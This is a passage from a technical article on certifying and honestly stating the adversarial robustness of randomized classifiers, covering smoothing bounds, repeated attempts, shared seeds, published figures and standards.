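The same formula bounds the error of a system that returns the label of a single noisy copy. The error is at most 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is 31% for p = 0.933 and a perturbation of length 0.5. The earlier bound by Pinot and colleagues limits how much an attack can add to the error, and it gives a total error of at most 45% in this case. The error stays at or below 5% for perturbations within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 1.645). This radius is 1.08 if 100,000 copies agreed. No such radius exists for p = 0.933, because the error already exceeds 5% without an attack.

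These calculations use the one-sided form, which ensures that the certified label gets more than half of the noisy copies throughout the radius. Under the two-sided form, a label can win with less than half, so a one-draw system could be wrong most of the time inside the certified radius.

### How α adds up

The error level α applies to each certificate separately. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001 may produce up to ten false certificates on average. For 500 images, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 39%.

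False certificates have little effect on the percentage of images certified. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, and their formula for correcting for false certificates lowers this to about 48% at 99.9% confidence. The choice of photographs adds more uncertainty, since chance could move the figure by about four points either way.

The chance that a certificate is false matters more if someone relies on every certificate being true. Dividing the total risk they tolerate by the number of certificates gives the α each one needs. For 10,000 certificates and a total risk of 0.1%, α is 10⁻⁷, which reduces the largest radius for 100,000 noisy copies only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

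Repeated runs raise the risk of error in the same way. With α = 0.001, an evaluator who runs CERTIFY ten times on the same input and keeps the largest radius has a risk of up to about 1% that the radius is wrong. PREDICT's α also applies to each answer separately, so an operator who expects N tries at an input should set α to the total tolerated risk divided by N.

### Systems that discard some of the noisy copies

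Some systems drop the noisy copies the network is unsure about and vote over the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then certify a radius that is too large. The theorem applies to the share of all noisy copies that get a given label, but the filtered vote uses the share of surviving copies. Since the number of surviving copies varies with the input, a perturbation can change that share more than the formula allows.

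In a one-dimensional example, the input is −0.1, σ is 1, and the filter keeps only points below −1, which get label 0, and points above 1, which get label 1. Of the surviving points, 57.6% get label 0, for which the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 from the input.

The correction is to count the discarded copies in the total and use the two-sided form. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten and one of two labels gets 90% of the rest. The usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, but the two labels have 9% and 1% of all copies, so the corrected radius is 0.49σ. In the example on the line, the corrected radius is exactly 0.1.

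Khilji and colleagues also examined a published system with a confidence filter and found label changes inside the radii that the usual formula gives. The formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. It also remains valid with steps that alter every noisy copy without discarding any, such as clipping colors to the valid range, because these steps count as part of f.

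### Small radii and expensive samples

Two common complaints about smoothing are that the radii are small and that sampling takes too much compute. The table shows the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, using their best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
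| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognize, even for a network trained on noisy images. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Changing each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual limit of 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. The highest certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report at a radius of 1.5 is 14%, so their certificates guarantee even less at the radius of 1.74 needed to cover the 8/255 limit.

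Newer networks have moderately improved these figures. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) compared the 2019 ImageNet network with a pipeline that cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model and classifies it with a large vision transformer. At σ = 0.5, the pipeline raised certified accuracy from 47.6% to 51.6% at radius 0.5 and from 41.1% to 48.2% at radius 0.75.

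The main reply is that a better attack cannot invalidate a proof. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell as attacks improved, whereas the 49% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019 still holds. Smoothing also compares well with other certification methods. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% accuracy with the 2019 network. The best figure they cite for a deterministic certificate is 41.2%, from LipNeXt, a much larger network.

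The deterministic certificate, however, takes one run of the network per image. Smoothing took 2,000 runs in this comparison and 100,000 in the original work, where certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. An evaluator can accept this delay because a test set needs certifying only once, but it is a bigger obstacle for an operator who wants a certificate for every incoming input. PREDICT takes only 0.15 seconds for 100 copies, but it returns no radius.

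### Cheaper certificates with marginal guarantees

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most certificates with a quick check that is allowed to be wrong occasionally. The method, ProxC, works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabeled, unattacked inputs of the kind the system will receive.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each one at a chosen radius r, and note which inputs it rejects.
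3. Add noise to each input once, and record how confident the network is in the input's label.
4. Choose the lowest confidence threshold that approves few enough of the rejected inputs.
5. In operation, take the label from a vote over 50 noisy copies. Approve it if the network's confidence on one further copy exceeds the threshold.

A false approval occurs when the check approves a label that a perturbation has changed. The symbol α now denotes the target maximum rate of false approvals, typically 5%. To allow for perturbations, step 4 uses a stricter level, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which is 1.6% for α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25.

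On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ProxC reduced the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51, but the share of images with a correct, approved label fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. At radius 0.5, the share fell from 47.6% to 28.0%, and at 0.75 the check approved no images. The operator can recover the lost approvals by running the full certificate whenever the quick check rejects an input, but this takes 829 runs per image at radius 0.14 and 1,512 at radius 0.5.

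The guarantee is marginal, which means that the 5% is an average over future inputs, the noise and the choice of calibration inputs. For each input, the attacker may still pick the worst perturbation before the noise is drawn. But the average says nothing about any particular input, whereas an ordinary smoothing certificate gives each input its own 99.9% confidence. This has several consequences:

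- Some kinds of input can be riskier than others. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the full certificate had rejected 12.4% of the deer photographs that ProxC approved, but only 3.8% of the ships.
- The 5% is a share of all inputs. If the check approves only 20% of inputs, up to a quarter of its approvals could be false.
- The attacker must not control which inputs arrive. Someone who can choose to submit only deer, or to resubmit one vulnerable photograph, is no longer facing the average.
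- One set of calibration inputs can be unlucky. With 500 calibration images at radius 0.12, the target was 2.97%, and the measured rate averaged 2.80% with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so many individual sets exceeded the target.

The deployed classifier can also still differ from the ideal one near the edge of the certified radius. The proof assumes that the certificate holds for the label the system returns, but the system chooses that label by a vote over only 50 noisy copies of the input.

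Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, consider an ideal vote over both random weights and noisy inputs, and bound its error under attack, averaged over inputs. Their confidence level refers to the random choice of training data. A claim of "99% confidence" can therefore refer to certification noise, calibration inputs or training data, and the reader needs to know which.

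### Smoothing for text

Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so smoothing a text classifier requires another kind of noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues use CERT-ED, which deletes each token independently with probability d and classifies what is left. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label over these random deletions.

The proof is simpler than for images. Suppose the attacker replaces r tokens. With probability d^r, the noise deletes all of the replaced tokens, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the probability of the leading label from p to no less than

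p − 1 + d^r.

Insertions and deletions do no more damage than replacements, so the bound covers every text the attacker can reach with r edits of any kind. If the bound is above 1/2, the label cannot change.

This limits the radius severely. With d = 0.9, the classifier receives only a tenth of the tokens on average, yet the bound cannot certify more than six edits even if p = 1, because 0.9⁷ is below 1/2. The bound also applies to a prediction from one random draw of deletions. For p = 0.99 and three edits, that prediction keeps the label with probability at least 72%, while the ideal vote is certain to keep it.

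Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on AG-News, a collection of news items on four topics. Certified accuracy was 91.0% with no edits, 84.7% with one, 60.3% with three and 14.5% with five. With their other check, which takes less computation but covers only insertions, certified accuracy was 66.3%, 23.5% and 4.5% for one, three and five inserted tokens. None of these certificates covers an attacker who adds a whole sentence, even if the sentence barely changes the meaning.

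## How to write the claim

Certificates, attack scores and votes over many draws support different statements about a randomized classifier, so a usable claim has to specify eight things.

### A template with eight slots

A claim can follow this pattern:

> [System] makes [the error that counts] on [inputs] with probability at most [τ] within [N] attempts. The attacker may make [changes] and knows [information] before choosing them. The system draws its random numbers by [method]. The evidence is [an attack or a proof], with [confidence level].

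In symbols, let D be the system as deployed, including any vote. The attacker follows a strategy A, which picks each submission from x + Δ and may use the answers to earlier ones. For an input x, the claim is

max over A of Pr[ D errs at least once in N attempts ] ≤ τ.

| Slot | Typical entry | What goes wrong if it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| System | Majority vote of 11 draws | A vendor can quote the score of a 50-draw vote for a product that uses one draw. |
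| Inputs | Photographs from the login camera | Readers apply the score to inputs that nobody tested. |
| Perturbation set | Up to 8/255 per color value | No experiment can clearly contradict the claim. |
| Attacker's knowledge | The weights and the noise distribution, but not the draw | The number could be the worst-case expected error or the much larger expected worst-case error. |
| Draws | Fresh for each answer, from a cryptographic generator | Readers may treat related draws as independent. |
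| Attempts | Five, then the account locks | Readers mistake the risk of one try for the total risk. |
| Failure probability | At most 0.001 for each input | A good average can hide inputs on which every attack succeeds. |
| Evidence | Proof, 99.9% confidence per input | Readers mistake a failed attack for a guarantee. |

The inputs slot matters even when the classifier stays the same. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion purifiers trained on different images. Robust accuracy, with scores averaged over 50 draws, was 35.48% for a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 7.65% for one trained on food images. The food-image purifier still gave 82.75% accuracy without an attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

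The claim should also state which errors count. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs classified as harmless. A single error rate that also includes harmless programs classified as malicious can hide a high rate of missed malware.

### Three claims and their faulty versions

Consider a filter that blocks banned images. It adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to each upload, classifies one noisy copy, and lets users upload a file as often as they like. Before launch, the operator classified 100,000 noisy copies of each banned image and listed the images for which every copy got the correct label. The smoothing bound then supports this claim:

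> For each listed image and every change of Euclidean length up to 0.36, a single upload gets past the filter with probability at most 0.001, and at least one of N uploads does with probability at most 1 − 0.999^N. The attacker may know the weights and the noise distribution but can't predict or influence the noise, which is fresh and independent for each upload. A proof establishes these bounds with 99.9% confidence for each image tested.

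In symbols, for every listed x and every ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.36,

Pr_r[ f(x + δ; r) ≠ y ] ≤ 0.001.

The radius is 0.5 × (3.81 − 3.09), where 3.81 is the value of Φ⁻¹(p) that 100,000 unanimous copies support and 3.09 is Φ⁻¹(0.999). The attacker's chance of success is at most 1% for ten uploads, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

A faulty version would be "An attacker has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a listed image past the filter." It is faulty because it omits the number of attempts, and the 0.1% applies to only one upload.

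A login system with a vote and an attempt limit needs a different claim, especially if the only evidence is an attack. Suppose a face recognition system takes the majority of 11 draws and locks an account after five failed attempts. Evaluators attack 500 photographs of impostors and save one altered version of each. They then submit each version up to five times, and the system accepts 30 of them at least once. This result supports the following claim:

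> When the listed attacks change each color value by up to 8/255, they get 6% of impostor photographs like those tested accepted within five attempts. Sampling error at 95% confidence is about two percentage points either way. The attacker knows everything except the random draws, which are made independently for each attempt.

Let v(x′) be the probability that one vote accepts the photograph x′, and let δ_A(x) be the change that the attack found for x. The evaluators estimated

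E over x of [ 1 − (1 − v(x + δ_A(x)))⁵ ] ≈ 0.06.

The faulty version is "At most 6% of impostors can get in within five attempts." This assumes that the attack found the worst possible change, but a better attack could get more photographs accepted.

A smoothed classifier can make a stronger claim than the upload filter from the same test results. Suppose it returns the most frequent label among 100 fresh noisy copies:

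> For each listed image and every change to it of Euclidean length up to 1.66, any single answer has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and ten answers have at most a 1% chance of including a wrong one. The attacker may know the weights and the noise distribution but can't predict or influence the noise, which is drawn independently for each answer. A proof supports this claim with 99.9% confidence for each image tested.

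Writing ĝ₁₀₀ for the deployed vote, the guarantee for an image whose certified label is correct is

Pr over the certification samples [ for every ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.66: Pr( ĝ₁₀₀(x + δ) ≠ y ) ≤ 0.001 ] ≥ 0.999.

Voting raises the radius from 0.36 to 1.66 without any new certification. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, the larger radius covers changing every color value by up to 7 of its 255 levels.

The claim "No change shorter than 1.91 can alter the system's label" is faulty because the 1.91 radius applies to the ideal classifier, not to the deployed vote of 100 copies.

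### Which claims convert into which

| Starting point | Desired claim | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-draw error at most τ for every perturbation | At least one error in N tries has probability at most 1 − (1 − τ)^N | Yes, if every try uses a fresh, independent draw |
| Per-draw error at most τ, with τ below 1/2 | A vote of K draws fails with probability at most exp(−2K(1/2 − τ)²) | Yes, if the K draws are independent |
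| Per-draw error at most τ when the draw is secret | The same limit when the attacker knows the draw | No |
| Some perturbation fools at most a share τ of draws | Unlimited tries on one input succeed with probability at most τ | Yes, if the system keeps one draw throughout |
| The ideal vote is correct within a radius | A vote of K draws is reliable within the same radius | No, only within a smaller one |
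| Average accuracy of A over inputs | A limit on the error for a particular input | No |
| Average accuracy of A over inputs | Average accuracy over N tries | Only a range, from A^N to A |
| Error rate under an attack | An upper bound on the error | No, only a lower bound |

A bound on one try converts to a bound on N tries even if the attacker changes the perturbation after each answer, because a fresh random draw gives each try at most a τ chance of success regardless of earlier tries.

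In the row on one kept draw, "some perturbation" means one chosen for each draw, so τ limits the expected worst-case error. If the system keeps a draw that no perturbation of an input can fool, further attempts on that input can't succeed.

Average accuracy doesn't support a claim about any particular input. A classifier can average 99.9% accuracy even if every attack attempt succeeds on one image in 1,000, and an attacker only needs to find that image.

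### Draws that are not independent

Video often breaks the assumption of independent draws. A vehicle's camera might deliver 30 frames a second while the software sets a new seed only once a second, so all 30 frames get the same noise. Suppose an altered stop sign has a per-draw error of 0.1, and ten consecutive frames are so similar that with the same noise they all get the same label.

| Event that causes harm | Fresh draw for each frame | One draw for all ten frames |
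|---|---|---|
| At least one frame is wrong | 65% | 10% |
| At least six frames are wrong | 0.015% | 10% |
| All ten frames are wrong | one in ten billion | 10% |

Sharing a seed makes a system safer if a single wrong frame causes harm, but it removes nearly all the protection from a system that acts only when several frames agree. Any vote loses protection in the same way, since 11 draws with the same noise are equivalent to one draw.

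For a sequence of inputs fixed in advance, if the per-draw error is at most τ, the chance of at least one error in N frames is at most Nτ, and the chance that all N are wrong is at most τ, however the draws are related. These limits do not apply to an attacker who can react to earlier answers, because that attacker may gradually learn a kept draw.

Reusing a seed across frames makes test results look more certain than they are. Suppose an evaluator sees no errors in 300 frames. If each frame used an independent draw, the per-draw error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the software changed the seed once every 30 frames, the test may have covered only ten draws, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to 26%.

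An evaluator can check for dependence by counting how often two successive answers to the same input are both wrong. With a per-draw error of 0.1, this should happen about 1% of the time if the draws are independent and 10% of the time if they are identical.

### Rewriting a published figure

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* introduces a randomized network, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). Its units, the oscillators, are points on a circle that repeatedly turn and adjust to their neighbors and to the image. They start each answer in random positions, which are the draw. The developers first train the network to match different views of the same photograph and then to label photographs. They use no adversarial inputs in training.

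Its 76.10% robust accuracy supports only this narrow statement:

> A trained OPL network classified 76.10% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a PGD attack that could change each color value by up to 8/255. The attack used 100 steps, five restarts and gradients averaged over five draws. The attacker knew the weights and the distribution of starting positions, but not the positions used for the answer. The system ran one network once per answer.

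This measurement comes from one attack, and another attack in the same paper lowered accuracy further. When the researchers made perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and submitted them to OPL, accuracy fell to 70.59%. Lucky draws during the attack can't explain this result, because the attacker prepared the perturbations without running OPL. A safer claim is therefore that OPL's robust accuracy against a single try is at most about 71%.

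Combining the two attacks could lower the accuracy further. OPL labels 86.81% of unaltered images correctly, so PGD lowered its accuracy by 10.71 points and the transferred perturbations lowered it by 16.22. If the two attacks fooled entirely different images, an attacker who used the more effective one on each image would reduce accuracy to about 60%.

The rewritten statement leaves several things open:

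- The search may have been weak. An attack prepared without access to OPL beat one with full access, which is one of the five signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. The paper itself acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score.
- The scoring rule is unclear. If one wrong answer in any of the five restarts counted as a success, some of the recorded errors may be due to chance, and accuracy against a single try of the PGD images could be higher than 76.10%.
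- There is no score for repeated submissions, for a vote, or for an attacker who knows the starting positions.
- The average does not show how the errors vary across images.
- The figure may not apply to other networks trained in the same way. Two runs with identical settings in the paper's table had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%.
- The length of training is uncertain. The main text describes 400 rounds of pretraining, but the table of further runs pairs the 86.81% accuracy on unaltered images with 700 rounds.

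The paper's main figure is 76.63 ± 0.76%, measured with AutoAttack's version for randomized classifiers using 20 draws per gradient. The 0.76 is the standard deviation across five trained networks, so it doesn't account for a possible stronger attack. The paper also ranks OPL above DiffPure, for which it quotes 71.29%. But Du and colleagues cut a DiffPure system to 45.69% with exact gradients, so the two scores being ranked may come from attacks of very different effectiveness.

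### The claim inside an assurance case

An assurance case for the login system might aim to show that an impostor has at most a 6% chance of getting in within five attempts. The attack result alone can't support this claim, so the argument needs four sub-claims, each of which some observation could defeat.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
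| Perturbation set: it contains the changes that real impostors make | Records of past fraud | An impostor gets in with a mask | A claim about small pixel changes only |
| Randomness: every draw is fresh, independent and unpredictable | Code review, tests of the generator and of repeated answers | Two sessions use the same noise, or someone predicts it | At best, a claim about attackers who know the draw, which needs its own test |
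| Attempt limit: nobody gets more than five tries | Tests of the lockout, server logs | An attacker resets the counter | A claim about a single attempt |
| Test strength: no practical attack does much better than those tested | Tuned adaptive attacks, checks of the gradients | A new attack gets more photographs accepted | A lower bound on the error |

Carlini and colleagues give two conditions for relying on a secret, which an evaluator can apply to the randomness sub-claim. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by sending queries. A seed meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if an attacker can't work out future draws from the system's answers.

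They also recommend that researchers test a defense only within its stated threat model. An impostor in a mask therefore does not disprove a claim about changes of up to 8/255, but does show that the claim is the wrong one for the login system, so the perturbation set needs its own sub-claim.

The weakest part of an argument based on attacks is usually the claim that the tests were strong enough, because it asserts that no better attack exists. Evaluators can only search for a better attack and report how they searched. The operator should repeat the tests whenever a relevant new attack appears.

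Testing random perturbations is a poor substitute for this search. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find it much sooner.

Within its radius, a certificate removes the need for the test-strength sub-claim. The operator instead has to show that the deployed noise follows the distribution in the proof, that the certification code is correct, and that the stated radius applies to the deployed number of copies.

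### Matching the claim to the use

For a login system, the claim should state an upper limit on the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over all permitted attempts. The limit has to cover an attacker's attempts across all accounts, not just those on a single account. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that the face recognition service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. At five attempts per account, 80,000 attempts would cover 16,000 accounts. If each account had a 0.1% chance of a wrong acceptance, attackers would get into about 16 of them.

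People tried to fool ID.me with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A robustness claim about a login system doesn't apply to any of these methods if it covers only small pixel changes.

Spam filtering needs a different number because a spammer sends the same message to many people. At a per-draw error of 0.001, at least one of a million copies will almost certainly get through, so a limit on "at least one error" isn't informative. The operator should limit the expected number of copies delivered, which is at most 1,000 here. The worst-case expected error determines this number, provided it covers the edits that spammers make. For a phishing message aimed at one employee, a single delivery may be enough, so the chance of at least one error matters again.

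In vehicle perception, the attacker may never send a query. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that put black and white stickers on road signs, with a pattern designed to work under different viewing conditions. The attacker chooses one sticker, and the vehicle then sees it from many positions. The quantity to limit is

max over stickers of Pr over views and draws [ the vehicle misreads the sign for long enough to act wrongly ].

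This probability covers the vehicle's whole approach to the sign, so the claim has to specify how many frames the vehicle combines and whether they share a random seed. A per-pixel limit such as 8/255 fits poorly because a sticker changes a small part of the image by a large amount.

### What the standards cover

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) covers parts of the problem. It lists randomized smoothing among three kinds of mitigation that have held up against attacks, and control of the random number generator among the capabilities an attacker might have. But its glossary describes EOT only as a way to make adversarial inputs survive changes such as a new camera angle, and it has no entry for randomized classifiers or repeated submissions. Its definition of a white-box attacker mentions the training data, architecture and hyperparameters but not the random draw.

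The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC (2021) surveys existing assessment methods, and ISO/IEC (2023) covers formal methods, which prove robustness properties mathematically. Neither document's published scope mentions randomized classifiers.

ISO/IEC still listed a third part, on statistical methods, as under development in June 2026, although voting on the draft had closed. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2025) propose measuring adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate under perturbations of a fixed maximum size, using attacks such as PGD. The draft contains no rules for averaging over draws, for EOT or for repeated attempts.

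Another clause in the draft could mislead someone assessing a randomized classifier. It requires evaluators to set a "critical probability" in advance and counts a network as robust if the probability of a violation is lower. The methods it describes estimate this probability by sampling inputs, so the randomness is in the input, not the classifier. A network could pass such a test even if one rare perturbation fools it on every draw. The critical probability can serve as τ only if the evaluator defines it over the classifier's draws under the worst perturbation.

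The draft mentions one technique that randomizes a network, Monte Carlo dropout, but as a measure of uncertainty. The evaluator runs the network several times and treats low variance in the predictions as a sign of robustness. Low variance is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker, because a perturbation that fools the network on every draw also produces it.

Some of the draft's requirements are still useful for randomized systems. ISO/IEC require developers to document the intended domain and justify their thresholds. They also recommend rechecking robustness when deployment changes the numerical precision or the software. For a randomized classifier, this check should include the random number generator and the code that sets the seed.

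### Whether to publish a deterministic version

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defenses against white-box attackers. They argue that a deterministic version removes the risk from resubmission and is easier to evaluate. For example, it allows a brute-force check called a subspace grid-sweep, which directly searches the area around an input for regions the classifier mislabels. With a randomized classifier, one wrong answer in such a search might be due to chance.

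The OPL results give some support to this recommendation. A variant trained without randomness had 76.81% robust accuracy, almost the same as the randomized version's 76.63%. The variant's training settings also differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, but it provides no evidence that the random starting positions help. Evaluators could also test the deterministic variant with the standard version of AutoAttack, which uses four attacks instead of the two in the version for randomized classifiers.

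The main argument against the recommendation is that the deterministic version may be much weaker, as DiffPure's lower scores with fixed or known noise suggest. An operator who deploys the published version with its public seed reveals the random draw to every attacker and can no longer rely on a smoothing certificate. The operator also loses the fresh noise that makes query attacks harder and, in some problems with three or more labels, a lower worst-case expected error than any deterministic classifier can achieve.

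Developers can get most of the benefit by publishing a deterministic version for testing and deploying the randomized one with secret, fresh draws. Each version needs its own claim. Developers should publish the deterministic version with several seeds, since one may be unusually good or bad. Its score measures how much robustness remains when attackers know the draw, and other researchers can reproduce the score exactly. If the two versions' scores are close, as they are for OPL, the developer has little reason to deploy the randomized version and accept the risk from resubmission.
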